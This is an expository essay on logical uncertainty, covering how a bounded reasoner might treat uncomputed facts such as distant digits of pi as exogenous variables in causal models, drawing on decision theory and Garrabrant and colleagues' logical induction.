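# Treating not-yet-computed logical facts as exogenous random variables for a bounded reasoner

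## What it means to treat an uncomputed fact as a random variable

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from premises or programs that a reasoner already has, rather than about the physical world. The usual example is a distant digit of pi. The definition of pi settles the quadrillionth decimal digit, but nobody has computed it. *Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) reports a record of 314 trillion digits, which took a server nearly 110 days to reach. A person who does not know the quadrillionth digit can still ask what else would be different if it were 7.

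If a particular digit of pi were 7, a machine that computed it correctly would print a 7, and anyone who had bet on 7 would win. Those consequences seem easy to work out, but it is less clear whether pi would be a different number or whether circles would change. One proposal for handling such questions borrows the tools that statisticians use for physical causes. It is meant for a bounded reasoner, an agent that has not derived, and may be unable to derive, everything that follows from what it knows. For such an agent, the digit is an uncomputed fact, one that logic settles but the agent has not yet worked out. The agent gives the fact a probability distribution, places it in a causal model as a variable with no causes inside the model, and works out what would follow if the variable took another value.

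People have long compared pi's digits to random sequences. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) describes how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that only 44 of the 607 decimals William Shanks had computed by hand were 7s, when about 61 would be expected if every digit were equally common. Either 7s were less common in pi, or the shortfall was ordinary random variation. De Morgan needed only probabilities to consider that question, but a reasoner also needs a causal model to ask what would differ if one digit were different.

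### Causal models and counterfactuals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the 1920s and the biologist Sewall Wright. This section uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version. A structural causal model contains endogenous variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables, and exogenous variables, also called background terms, which have no equation and take their values from outside the model. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

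In Pearl's framework, as *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) restates it, an exogenous variable may have causes, but they lie outside the model. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, makes the same point with a model of slippery pavements in which the season has no arrows pointing into it. The Earth's orbit and tilt produce the seasons, but the modeller can leave them out because they affect the pavement only through the season.

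A cut-down version of that pavement is enough to show the machinery. Let R stand for rain overnight, S for the sprinkler having run, and W for a wet pavement in the morning, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- R = U_R, where U_R is 1 with probability 1/5
- S = U_S, where U_S is 1 with probability 1/2
- W = 1 if R = 1 or S = 1, and otherwise 0

The U terms are exogenous and independent of each other. A diagram of the model usually omits them and shows an arrow from R to W and one from S to W. R and S are then roots, nodes with no arrows pointing into them.

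Suppose someone sees that the pavement is wet. Conditioning means updating every probability on an observation like this one. The pavement is dry only if it didn't rain and the sprinkler didn't run, which has probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5. It is therefore wet with probability 3/5, and seeing it wet raises the probability of rain from 1/5 to (1/5) ÷ (3/5) = 1/3. Now suppose the person instead wets the pavement with a hose. This is an intervention, or surgery, written do(W = 1), and it replaces the equation for W with W = 1. The probability of rain stays at 1/5, because hosing the pavement doesn't affect whether it rained last night.

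A counterfactual combines conditioning and intervention. It states what would have been the case had some variable differed, given what was in fact observed. Suppose the pavement is wet this morning and we ask whether it would have been wet with the sprinkler off. Pearl's recipe has three steps. In abduction, we infer the background terms from the evidence, which puts the probability of rain at 1/3. In action, we set S to 0 by surgery. In prediction, we recompute whether the pavement is wet. With the sprinkler off, it is wet exactly when it rained, so the probability is 1/3. Without the morning's evidence it would have been 1/5. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) presents the recipe as a single algorithm that reduces to ordinary conditioning when the action step is empty and to a plain intervention when the abduction step is empty.

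The first step is the most demanding because it requires a view of how chance enters. In a dice game, the example used in *What is a counterfactual*, one has to know whether a replay would bring the same roll or a fresh one. Observed frequencies do not settle this, as an example in the forum exchange *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* shows. Suppose A and B are true-or-false variables, and B matches A three times in four whatever A is. A hidden switch might make B copy A three quarters of the time and reverse it otherwise. Alternatively, B might copy A half the time and otherwise come out true or false with equal chance, regardless of A. Both mechanisms produce the same statistics, but they give different answers when both variables were false and we ask what B would have been had A been true. Under the first, B would certainly have been true, since the match shows that the switch was on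 "copy". Under the second, the probability is only 2/3, because a third of the matches are accidents in which B would have stayed false. Pearl makes every equation deterministic and puts all the uncertainty into the exogenous variables, which forces the modeller to commit to one mechanism. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the model handles its noise terms.

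Pearl's models also rest on the Markov condition, which requires the background terms to be independent, so that the arrows explain every correlation. Yudkowsky gives an example that violates it. Someone rolls a die and sends the result in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and to Neptune, where two confederates each roll another die and add the number in the envelope. A modeller who draws the two sums as separate systems will wrongly predict that they are independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelopes is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune cannot be 4. The modeller can fix this by adding the number in the envelopes as a variable, with an arrow to each sum.

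### Surgery on a mathematical fact

Surgery on the sprinkler is harmless because we can remove its equation and keep the rest of the model. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) quotes a remark that this operation lets a variable differ from its actual value "without creating logical contradiction". In a model without loops, the change then affects only the variable's descendants.

Conditioning and surgery both fail when a digit of pi replaces the sprinkler and the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its axioms. If the digit is 3, the reasoner gives 7 a probability of zero, so conditioning on 7 means dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this breakdown for an agent considering an action it knows it will not take. If surgery sets the digit to 7, the axioms still prove that it is 3, so the reasoner holds a contradiction, from which everything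 follows. Cutting one line of proof may not help, because there can be several ways to infer the same proposition. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* encounters this difficulty in adapting causal graphs to logic. To avoid the contradiction, the reasoner would have to change other truths, but it has no rule for choosing which ones. For example, Shanks's contemporaries computed pi from the identity π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239). If one digit of pi changes and the others stay the same, either the identity fails or the arctangents change too, along with whatever else depends on them. A causal model specifies what to hold fixed for a coin or a sprinkler, but logical uncertainty comes with no such model, as *counterfactuals thick and thin* observes.

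The bounded reasoner is better placed because it has not derived the 3, so as far as it can tell, any of the ten digits might be right. It adds a variable D for the digit, with the equation D = U_D, and assigns a probability to each value of U_D, say a tenth. It draws arrows from D to whatever it believes depends on the digit, such as the printout of a machine that will compute it and the payout on a bet. The intervention do(D = 7) replaces the equation D = U_D with D = 7, and the printout and the payout change accordingly. The weather and circles stay the same because the reasoner drew no arrows from D to them.

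The equation D = U_D lets us intervene on the digit D. In the standard definitions, which *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) reviews, interventions apply only to endogenous variables, because an exogenous variable has no equation to delete. The equation makes D endogenous but only copies its background term, so D is still a root, and intervening on it yields the same probabilities as conditioning on it. Calling the digit itself exogenous is shorthand for this arrangement.

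*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposes building a causal graph with "nodes corresponding to the unknown outputs of known computations" and computing counterfactuals by surgery on those nodes. The digit of pi is then like the season in the pavement model, because the graph leaves out its full explanation, which is its derivation from the definition of pi. But that derivation is already implicit in axioms the reasoner accepts, whereas no amount of thinking about pavements will reveal the Earth's orbit, which explains the season.

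*sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, a self-described rough sketch, proposes that an agent may use a logical counterfactual exactly when the agent does not explicitly know it to be false. For example, an agent that has not factored 3,871 may suppose that it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is three times as large, is not. If the agent later finds that 3,871 is 7 × 7 × 79, it drops the supposition and anything that rested on it alone. It can still conclude that 11,613 is composite, because 11,613 is a multiple of three whether or not 3,871 is prime. The rule keeps the agent from encountering contradictions, but "3,871 is prime" still contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, so in classical logic it implies that 2 + 2 = 5. The agent avoids that conclusion only because it cannot check the implication without doing the calculation that would end the supposition.

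*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests treating the position of the digit as the random variable. Someone who asked about the 10,000th digit of pi might have asked about the 10,001st instead, and the answer could then have been different with no change to mathematics. This approach is consistent, but it replaces a question about pi with a question about the person asking. A reasoner who wants to know what follows if the 10,000th digit is 7 still has no answer.

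### Why decision theorists want it

Much of the interest in the proposal comes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A Predictor with a flawless record fills two boxes and leaves before the player chooses. Box A visibly holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor foresaw that the player would take only B, and nothing if it foresaw the player taking both. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, and because people who take only B find the million, it recommends taking only B. Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, which does not change B's contents, so it recommends taking both boxes to gain an extra $1,000 whatever B contains.

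On Yudkowsky's analysis, the causal theory's graph lacks a node for the output of the player's decision procedure. The player's act and the Predictor's forecast both depend on this output, which is an uncomputed fact while the player is still deliberating. Yudkowsky adds it as a variable, with one arrow to the act and another to the forecast. Setting the variable to "take only B" now changes the forecast too, and the player receives the million. Classical game theory excludes this kind of dependence by assuming that other agents' policies stay the same when one agent changes its behaviour, a premise that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls "decoupledness".

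Yudkowsky uses an invented medical case to argue for surgery over conditioning, even though conditioning is simpler and also leads an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In his example, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, against 10 per cent of those who do not, but only because a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers die and 99 per cent of abstainers; among non-carriers, 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, yet an agent that simply conditions on its own chewing will avoid it. Surgery on the output of the decision is meant to get both cases right, taking one box and chewing the gum, but it can do so only if surgery on an uncomputed fact makes sense.

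Whether it does depends on three questions. Is the intervention coherent, when the reasoner's own axioms may refute the value being set? Are the results stable, or would another hour of computing reverse them? And what do the results depend on besides the mathematics? The case of A and B suggests that the modeller's choices will matter a good deal, and some circles stayed the same when D became 7 only because an arrow was missing. These questions arise at different points in the procedure. The reasoner has to choose its variables, give them probabilities, intervene on one of them, decide what stays fixed during the intervention, and maintain the model as its computations proceed. The choice of variables comes first, and it matters even in a case as simple as two calculators working on the same multiplication.

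## Choosing which computations become variables

Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that will both multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at the same moment. Beforehand, a traveller inspects both machines transistor by transistor and confirms that each is about to do this multiplication. The traveller doesn't work out the answer, but hears from a reliable source that it is either 669186 or 669168. Multiplying the last digits would show which is correct, but suppose the traveller doesn't think of that and gives each number a probability of 50 per cent. Yudkowsky leaves open where this probability comes from.

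The traveller should be sure that the screens will agree. There is a 50 per cent chance that both will show 669186, and the same chance that both will show 669168. A causal graph containing only physical things gives a different answer. Let C_M and C_N be the physical states of the two calculators, O_M and O_N the numbers they display, and F the factory that made them both. Arrows run from F to each calculator and from each calculator to its screen. The shared factory could explain why the screens agree, but only for someone who hasn't looked inside the machines. The traveller already knows C_M and C_N, and every path between the screens passes through them. The graph therefore makes the outputs independent:

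P(O_M, O_N | C_M, C_N) = P(O_M | C_M, C_N) × P(O_N | C_M, C_N)

This gives a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25 per cent, that both screens show 669186. It also gives a 50 per cent chance that they disagree, which the traveller knows won't happen.

The example of the dice in Mongolia and on Neptune had a similar problem, but its missing variable was a number in an envelope, which someone could open. In this case, the traveller has already inspected everything physical. Drawing an arrow from one screen to the other won't help, because light takes about four hours to reach Neptune and smashing the Mongolian screen wouldn't affect the other. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), which retells the story with a Mayan and a Chinese calculator, considers merging the two outputs into one node, but that fails too because one device might have a faulty carry mechanism while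 the other works.

Yudkowsky's repair is a latent node, a variable that nobody observes directly, for the output of the abstract computation 678 × 987. With this node, O_P, the model is:

- F = f₁(U₁)
- C_M = f₂(F)
- C_N = f₃(F)
- O_P = f₄(U₄)
- O_M = f₅(O_P, C_M)
- O_N = f₆(O_P, C_N)

The background term U₄ belongs to O_P alone and makes it 669186 or 669168 with equal probability. When C_M is a working calculator set to multiply 678 by 987, f₅ copies O_P to the screen and f₆ copies it to the screen on Neptune. Inspecting the machines leaves O_P uncertain, so the screens still vary together, and the probability that both show 669186 is 50 per cent. The model assumes that U₄ is independent of U₁, which seems safe unless someone at the factory chose this multiplication because of its answer.

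Yudkowsky uses four bets to show what the missing node would cost. The expected payouts follow from the two models:

| Bet | Price | Expected payout without O_P | Expected payout with O_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if both of these happen | 10 cents | $25 | $0 |
| $2.10 if at least one happens | $2 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

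The models give the same probabilities for each screen on its own. But without O_P, the traveller would pay up to $25 for the third bet even though it cannot win. The traveller would also turn down the fourth bet, which cannot lose.

### What the node stands for

The node O_P represents the traveller's ignorance, which follows the same rules as ignorance about a physical cause. A traveller who sees 669186 on a pocket calculator learns O_P, and therefore what both distant screens will show. Once the traveller knows O_P, any remaining doubt about one screen, such as whether stray radiation will hit its circuits, is independent of doubt about the other. Yudkowsky does not claim that computations exist in some Platonic realm, or that the arrow from O_P to a screen in Mongolia means a product can push on transistors. Fundamental physics has no object called a "calculator" either, but a node with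 that label still gives good predictions.

Logical uncertainty still differs from uncertainty about dice, which is uncertainty about which possible world is the real one. In one of the traveller's two scenarios, 678 × 987 has the wrong value, so no such world could exist. Yudkowsky calls these scenarios "impossible possible worlds", a phrase from the philosopher M. J. Cresswell. The graph is therefore specific to a reasoner, since someone who has already done the multiplication would treat O_P as a constant.

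Some readers still found the abstract node suspicious. One commenter on the forum post *Decision theory* said that "platonic computation" had started to sound like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The commenter proposed relating the two physical processes directly, just as we can call two plants similar without supposing that both are copies of an ideal plant. This works well enough for two perfect calculators, since the modeller can require that their screens match.

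Comparing readings directly works less well for calculators that make mistakes. Yudkowsky also considers three error-prone calculators, two of which read 17 and one 18. Most people would conclude that the right answer is probably 17, and the natural graph has one node for the answer with an arrow to each calculator. Suppose that 17 and 18 were equally likely beforehand, and that each calculator independently shows the right number with probability 0.9 and the other number with probability 0.1. The readings have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the answer is 17, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is 18. The probability of 17 is therefore 0.081 ÷ 0.090, or 90 per cent. Without a node for the answer, the modeller can represent that two readings agree and one differs, but not that any of them is wrong.

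Yudkowsky was not sure that this graph was correct, and thought it might be more principled to be uncertain about which mathematical fact each calculator depends on. If the sum was 8 + 9, for example, the third calculator might have a sticking key and be correctly adding 9 + 9. The difference matters when machines share a fault. Suppose the two calculators that read 17 contain the same chip and always succeed or fail together. They then count as one reading of 17 against one reading of 18, and the probability of 17 falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent.

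The record rules for y-cruncher, a program used to set many records for computing mathematical constants to trillions of digits, guard against this possibility by normally requiring two computations by independent methods. Two ways of computing the square root of pi do not qualify if both use the same square-root routine, because a bug there would give the same wrong digits twice. In the graph, both results would then have arrows from the buggy routine's output, and neither would have an arrow from the true square root.

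### One node or several

A node must have a single value, so Yudkowsky distinguishes computations from algorithms. An algorithm is a template whose output varies with its inputs. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm; setting X to 987 and supplying 678 gives a computation with one fixed output. The theory assumes that the same computation gives the same output everywhere. If a modeller labelled the node O_P "multiplication", it would need one value for a calculator working on 678 × 987 and another for a calculator working on 12 × 12.

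Yudkowsky's rule is that a bounded reasoner needs a latent node whenever the same computation has more than one physical instance. If only one calculator and nobody else were doing the multiplication, the modeller could leave out O_P and put the uncertainty into the screen's background term. The rule covers identical computations, but different computations can also depend on each other. Suppose a third calculator is working on 679 × 987. Its answer is 987 more than the others', so it will show 670173 if they show 669186, and 670155 if they show 669168. If the modeller gives this product its own independent root, the graph assigns a 25 per cent chance to 669186 appearing alongside 670155, which repeats the original mistake. The modeller can fix this by drawing an arrow from O_P to the new node and setting that node to O_P + 987. But the modeller could equally make the new node the root and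 set O_P to 987 less, and the choice matters once someone intervenes.

A model can instead use one node for a whole family of computations. The node's value is a function, such as the table of products of two three-digit numbers, which has 810,000 entries. The reasoner encodes any relation it has noticed between entries in the probabilities it assigns to different tables, so arrows between products are unnecessary. But "suppose 678 × 987 were 669168" no longer picks out a single value of the node, because many tables contain that entry. The reasoner also has to specify the other 809,999 entries.

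Decision theorists have nevertheless moved towards using one node for a family of computations. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out a successor to Yudkowsky's theory. It says that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, as two calculators do when both add 6288 and 1048. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes such an agent as choosing a rule for acting rather than a single act. A family node suits this agent because it wants to know what would follow from a different rule. For a question about one product or one digit, a node for that computation is better, with arrows for whatever relations the reasoner has noticed.

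The reasoner may also be unsure whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs. It can still give this a probability, as it does with any other uncomputed fact, even though no general procedure can decide the question for every pair of programs. This answers an objection to abstract nodes in another comment on *Decision theory*, which calls the question "effectively meaningless" because we may never know the answer.

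Suppose the calculator on Neptune runs unfamiliar code, and the traveller is 80 per cent sure that it computes 678 × 987. If it doesn't, the traveller thinks it is equally likely to show either of the same two numbers, whatever the calculator in Mongolia shows. The probability that both screens show 669186 is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one shared node and 25 per cent for two independent ones. If the screens match, the probability that the programs are equivalent rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89 per cent. The graph needs a node for each output and another for whether the programs are equivalent.

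Matching outputs do not prove a shared computation, and sometimes they are poor evidence of one. Suppose a friend has seen both the Mongolian screen and a card with a number printed on it, and tells the traveller that the numbers match without saying what they are. The traveller is now as sure that the card agrees with the screen as that the two calculators agree. But the card isn't computing anything, and it would carry the same number even if the product had been different. Its correlation with the screen comes from the friend's report, which depends on both.

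Yudkowsky has suggested a test that separates these cases. A shared computation should account for the correlation only if the reasoner could learn of the correlation before anyone has run the computation, for instance by reading two programs and seeing that they must agree. The card fails this test because the friend had to wait for the screen. *Functional Decision Theory* likewise denies that statistical correlation is enough for subjunctive dependence. The test gives clear answers for cards and identical calculators, but not for how to draw the graph for two programs that share half their code. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that interventions on logical variables would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

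### What counts as not yet computed

It is tempting to think of pi's digits as a queue in which each one has to wait for those before it. Some algorithms do work like that, and a modeller who had one of them in mind might draw an arrow from every digit to the next. But Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, showed how to reach a distant binary or hexadecimal (base-16) digit without finding the earlier ones. Their method uses this identity, now known as the Bailey-Borwein-Plouffe or BBP formula:

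π = Σ (1/16ⁱ) × [4/(8i+1) − 2/(8i+4) − 1/(8i+5) − 1/(8i+6)], summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

Multiplying the sum by 16ᵈ moves the point d places to the right, so the hexadecimal digit just after position d becomes the first one after the point, and we can drop all whole numbers. The early terms contain fractions such as 16^(d−i)/(8i+1), where only the remainder of the division matters. With d = 3 and i = 1, for example, the fraction is 256/9, or 28 and 4/9, and we can drop the 28. Repeated squaring finds the remainder without writing out the huge power of 16. The terms beyond i = d shrink so fast that only a few of them matter. Adding up the fractions gives the digit, in time nearly proportional to d and with almost no memory.

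Individual digits of pi have been computed well beyond the end of the continuous record. *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!* (Sze, 2010) reported the binary digit in its title. In December 2016 Takahashi (2016) announced the 100 quadrillionth hexadecimal digit, which is A, the symbol for ten. He did two runs, each taking about 320 hours on 512 nodes of a supercomputer, and started the second one position earlier as a check. The 314 trillion decimals that Guinness World Records recognised correspond to about 261 trillion hexadecimal digits, according to StorageReview's *Benchmark Validation File* (2025). Takahashi's digit is more than 380 times as far out, and almost all the digits in between remain unknown.

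Even when a record computation of pi covers a continuous run of digits, the last ones can be known first. Under the rules on the y-cruncher site, record-setters can check their result by using the BBP formula to compute the final hexadecimal digits separately. For the 300-trillion-digit record of 2025, the main computation took 225 days and the check about six hours. The site's maintainer often runs this check as the main computation nears its end, so he may have the final digits before it finishes. Arrows from each digit to the next would therefore describe how one program works rather than anything about pi.

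A fact is "not yet computed" for a reasoner who has neither looked it up nor worked it out, even if someone else has computed it. Takahashi's digit, for example, has been public since 2016, but such a reasoner can still give it a node and treat Takahashi's announcement as one of the digit's effects, like the number on a calculator's screen.

How long a digit of pi should remain a variable also depends on the base. Bailey and colleagues knew of no identity like theirs for decimal digits, and a computer search for one of the same general form found none. *A formula for the n'th digit of π and π^n* (2022) gives an explicit formula for any decimal digit, but it relies on Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that become very laborious to compute. The record at the time was the 100 millionth Bernoulli number, far short of the quadrillionth. A reasoner with a supercomputer could find the quadrillionth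 hexadecimal digit of pi in days, but no comparable shortcut is known for the quadrillionth decimal digit, so it is likely to remain a variable for much longer.

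## Assigning probabilities to facts that logic already settles

The traveller with the two calculators gave each possible product a probability of 50 per cent, and a probability of one tenth seemed natural for each value of an unknown digit of pi. The standard rules of probability permit neither assignment. They give every logical truth a probability of 1, and they require P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, because B is true whenever A is. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply these rules to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, the axioms of arithmetic prove it, so they also prove that 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. In that case, anyone who accepts the axioms and follows the rules must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

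Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace it at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. It also weakens a well-known argument for the rules. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that only someone who follows the rules is safe from one. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that, in de Finetti's version, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the customer doesn't. Someone who has multiplied 678 by 987 could charge the traveller 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the product is 669168, and be certain of keeping the money. By this standard, the traveller was irrational to have any doubt about the product.

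Four proposals relax different parts of the standard. Three come from philosophy and mainly allow for doubt about logic. The fourth, from Garrabrant and colleagues, also tries to show which probabilities a reasoner should end up with.

### Making room for doubt

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal addressed a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the drift, physicists counted this strongly in his favour, although nobody had observed anything new. But under Bayes' theorem, evidence that was already certain can't raise a theory's probability. Garber answered that physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that general relativity entails the drift.

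To let a reasoner be unsure of such a fact, Garber adds a new atomic sentence to the language for each claim of the form "A entails B". An atomic sentence is a bare letter with no internal structure, so it can be true or false without contradiction, and the standard rules allow it any probability. One further condition gives the letter its meaning:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

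A reasoner who is certain of A, and certain that A entails B, must then be certain of B.

The same device works for arithmetic. Let X stand for "678 × 987 = 669186". If X is just a letter, the traveller may give it a probability of 50 per cent, as if it were "the coin landed heads", or equally 1 per cent. If Y stands for "679 × 987 = 670173", the traveller may also treat X and Y as independent, unless somebody adds the connection between them by hand. Causal models have the same strengths and weaknesses. The root O_P is in effect a new letter, and the arrows leading out of it represent only the connections that the modeller has added.

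Garber's reasoner must also be omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A formula with 50 different sentence letters has more than a quadrillion possible combinations of truth values, and the reasoner must immediately know whether the formula is true in all of them.

Ian Hacking had suggested in 1967 that we leave the sentences as they are and change what counts as possible. On his view, something is possible for a person who doesn't know it to be false. Someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they haven't yet drawn the inference. The rules of probability then apply only to what the person has worked out, so a bookmaker who has secretly done the multiplication no longer shows that the traveller is irrational.

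In 2004, Haim Gaifman made a similar idea more precise, with arithmetical statements in mind. The reasoner has a finite stock of sentences and has recognised certain implications among them. Its probabilities have to be coherent only over that stock. Suppose the traveller's stock contains only "the product is 669186" and "the product is 669168", and the traveller knows that exactly one of them is true. Any two probabilities that add up to 1 are coherent. If the traveller then adds the sentence "the product ends in 6" and notices that 8 × 7 = 56, coherence requires a probability of 1 for 669186 and 0 for 669168.

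The traveller's probabilities changed a great deal in this example only because the traveller thought of another sentence. A bounded reasoner's probabilities should change in this way, but the approach doesn't say what they should be beforehand. Both 50 per cent and 1 per cent were coherent before the traveller thought about last digits. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about Hacking. If we suspend a rule until the reasoner has proved the implication, we still need to know what probabilities to assign until then.

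In 1975, Jaakko Hintikka proposed using possible worlds instead of sentences. We can think of a statement's probability as the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. If every world is logically consistent, a theorem is true in all of them and gets probability 1. Hintikka therefore admits some inconsistent worlds, the "impossible possible worlds" that Yudkowsky mentions in discussing the traveller, as long as their contradictions are deep enough. Depth is roughly the number of objects that one has to consider together. Logicians picture an urn whose contents may change between draws. Someone who draws only two or three balls could mistake it for an ordinary urn, but a longer series of draws would reveal the changes. A reasoner of depth d keeps every world in which no contradiction appears within d draws. As d increases, the reasoner discards more worlds. Each inconsistent world is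 eventually discarded, but no general method can tell in advance how deep its contradiction is.

Depth is not a very good measure of effort. A contradiction built only from "and", "or" and "not" has no depth because it involves no objects, yet finding it may take an enormous amount of work. Jens Christian Bjerring raised a more general difficulty in 2013, arguing that if we try to keep only the worlds whose contradictions are hard to find, we end up with either no inconsistent worlds or far too many.

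Consider a world in which 678 × 987 = 669168, and suppose that this world is complete, meaning that every sentence is either true or false in it. A short calculation gives a different answer:

- 678 × 987 = 678 × 1000 − 678 × 13
- 678 × 13 = 8814
- 678,000 − 8814 = 669186

Each of these lines must be true or false in the world. If all three are true, the product is both 669186 and 669168, which is an obvious contradiction. If one is false, such as the second, we can split it into simpler steps and ask about those. However long the proof is, the first line that is false in the world follows in a single step from lines that are true in it, so the contradiction is easy to find. This holds for every complete world that is inconsistent. If we exclude worlds with easy contradictions, only consistent worlds are left, and the reasoner is omniscient again. If we admit them, the reasoner may be unable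 to rule out even the plainest falsehoods.

One possible solution is to use incomplete worlds, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. A world that Hintikka describes only to depth d is incomplete because the description doesn't settle deeper sentences. But the probabilities of a sentence and its negation may then add up to less than 1, because some worlds count towards neither. That would be awkward for a causal model, where the probabilities of a digit's ten values must add up to 1.

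### Prices for logical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues return to betting but limit what the bettors can compute. Their reasoner runs a market in which each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ that day, and anyone can buy or sell shares at that price. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

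The traders in this market can study all the prices so far, but they must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to work out their orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We judge a trader by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if its prices are computable and no efficient trader can exploit it.

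Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then, and every later share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader exploits the market, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. A trader also doesn't have to wait for proofs of the sentences it buys. If arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove either one, a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares that are together worth at least $10.

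The traders' orders also have to change gradually as prices change. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this condition with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy the sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, every price would be wrong. If their orders shift gradually, there is some price at which they neither buy nor sell. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea to construct a logical inductor. They find prices at which a given trader would make no trades, combine more and more traders into one as the days pass, and set each day's prices against the combined trader.

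Many results follow from the fact that nobody can exploit the market. For example, the price of each sentence converges, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey all the standard rules of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. But a bounded reasoner has little use for these limiting prices, because they are those of a logically omniscient reasoner, who would price "this digit is a 7" at either $0 or $1.

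The results about prices before a proof arrives are more useful. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, no single proof covers all inputs, and the program takes longer and longer to run as the input grows. For large n, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day n that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if the run won't finish for another million years. Its prices for the three outputs will also add up to about $1, although it may have no idea which is right. The same theorem applies to the ten possible values of a digit, so the modeller can expect roughly the distribution that a root requires, unlike with Hintikka's incomplete worlds.

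Nearly all the guarantees for logical inductors hold only "for large n", with poor bounds on how large n must be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing about any particular sentence on any particular day. Their algorithm isn't designed to save computing time or to choose which questions to think about, and they describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also had to give up the attractive property that a reasoner approaches certainty in a true generalisation as it checks more and more cases, because no computable method can always do this and also be coherent in the limit.

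### Where the tenth for pi comes from

The abstract of *Logical Induction* promises a probability of about 10 per cent for "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large, if late digits are difficult to predict. The theorem behind this promise concerns sequences of sentences that look random to the reasoner. Let T_i be 1 if the ith sentence in the sequence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Let w_i be a weight between 0 and 1, chosen by an efficient rule that can make use of the market's prices. The weights must have an infinite total, but otherwise the rule can concentrate on whichever sentences seem most promising. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

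(w₁T₁ + … + w_nT_n) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_n) → p

If nobody can efficiently pick out a part of the sequence in which the sentences are true more or less often than in the rest, the theorem shows that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. If prices stayed too low on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and make a profit on average.

This doesn't apply to the digits of pi taken in order from the first. Known programs compute the first n digits in a time that grows only slightly faster than n, so an efficient trader can work out the nth digit by day n, and the market's prices have to reflect it. For large n, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n will be close to 0 or $1 rather than near 10 cents.

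Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by using very sparse digits. Their nth sentence is about the digit of pi at position A(n, n), where A is the fast-growing Ackermann function. On the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is so large that even its number of digits is too long to write out. The gaps have to be this extreme because prices can contain the results of the inductor's own computations, which may run for much longer than any trader's. If these digits are hard to predict, the inductor will give each one about a 10 per cent probability of being a 7 until it can compute the answer.

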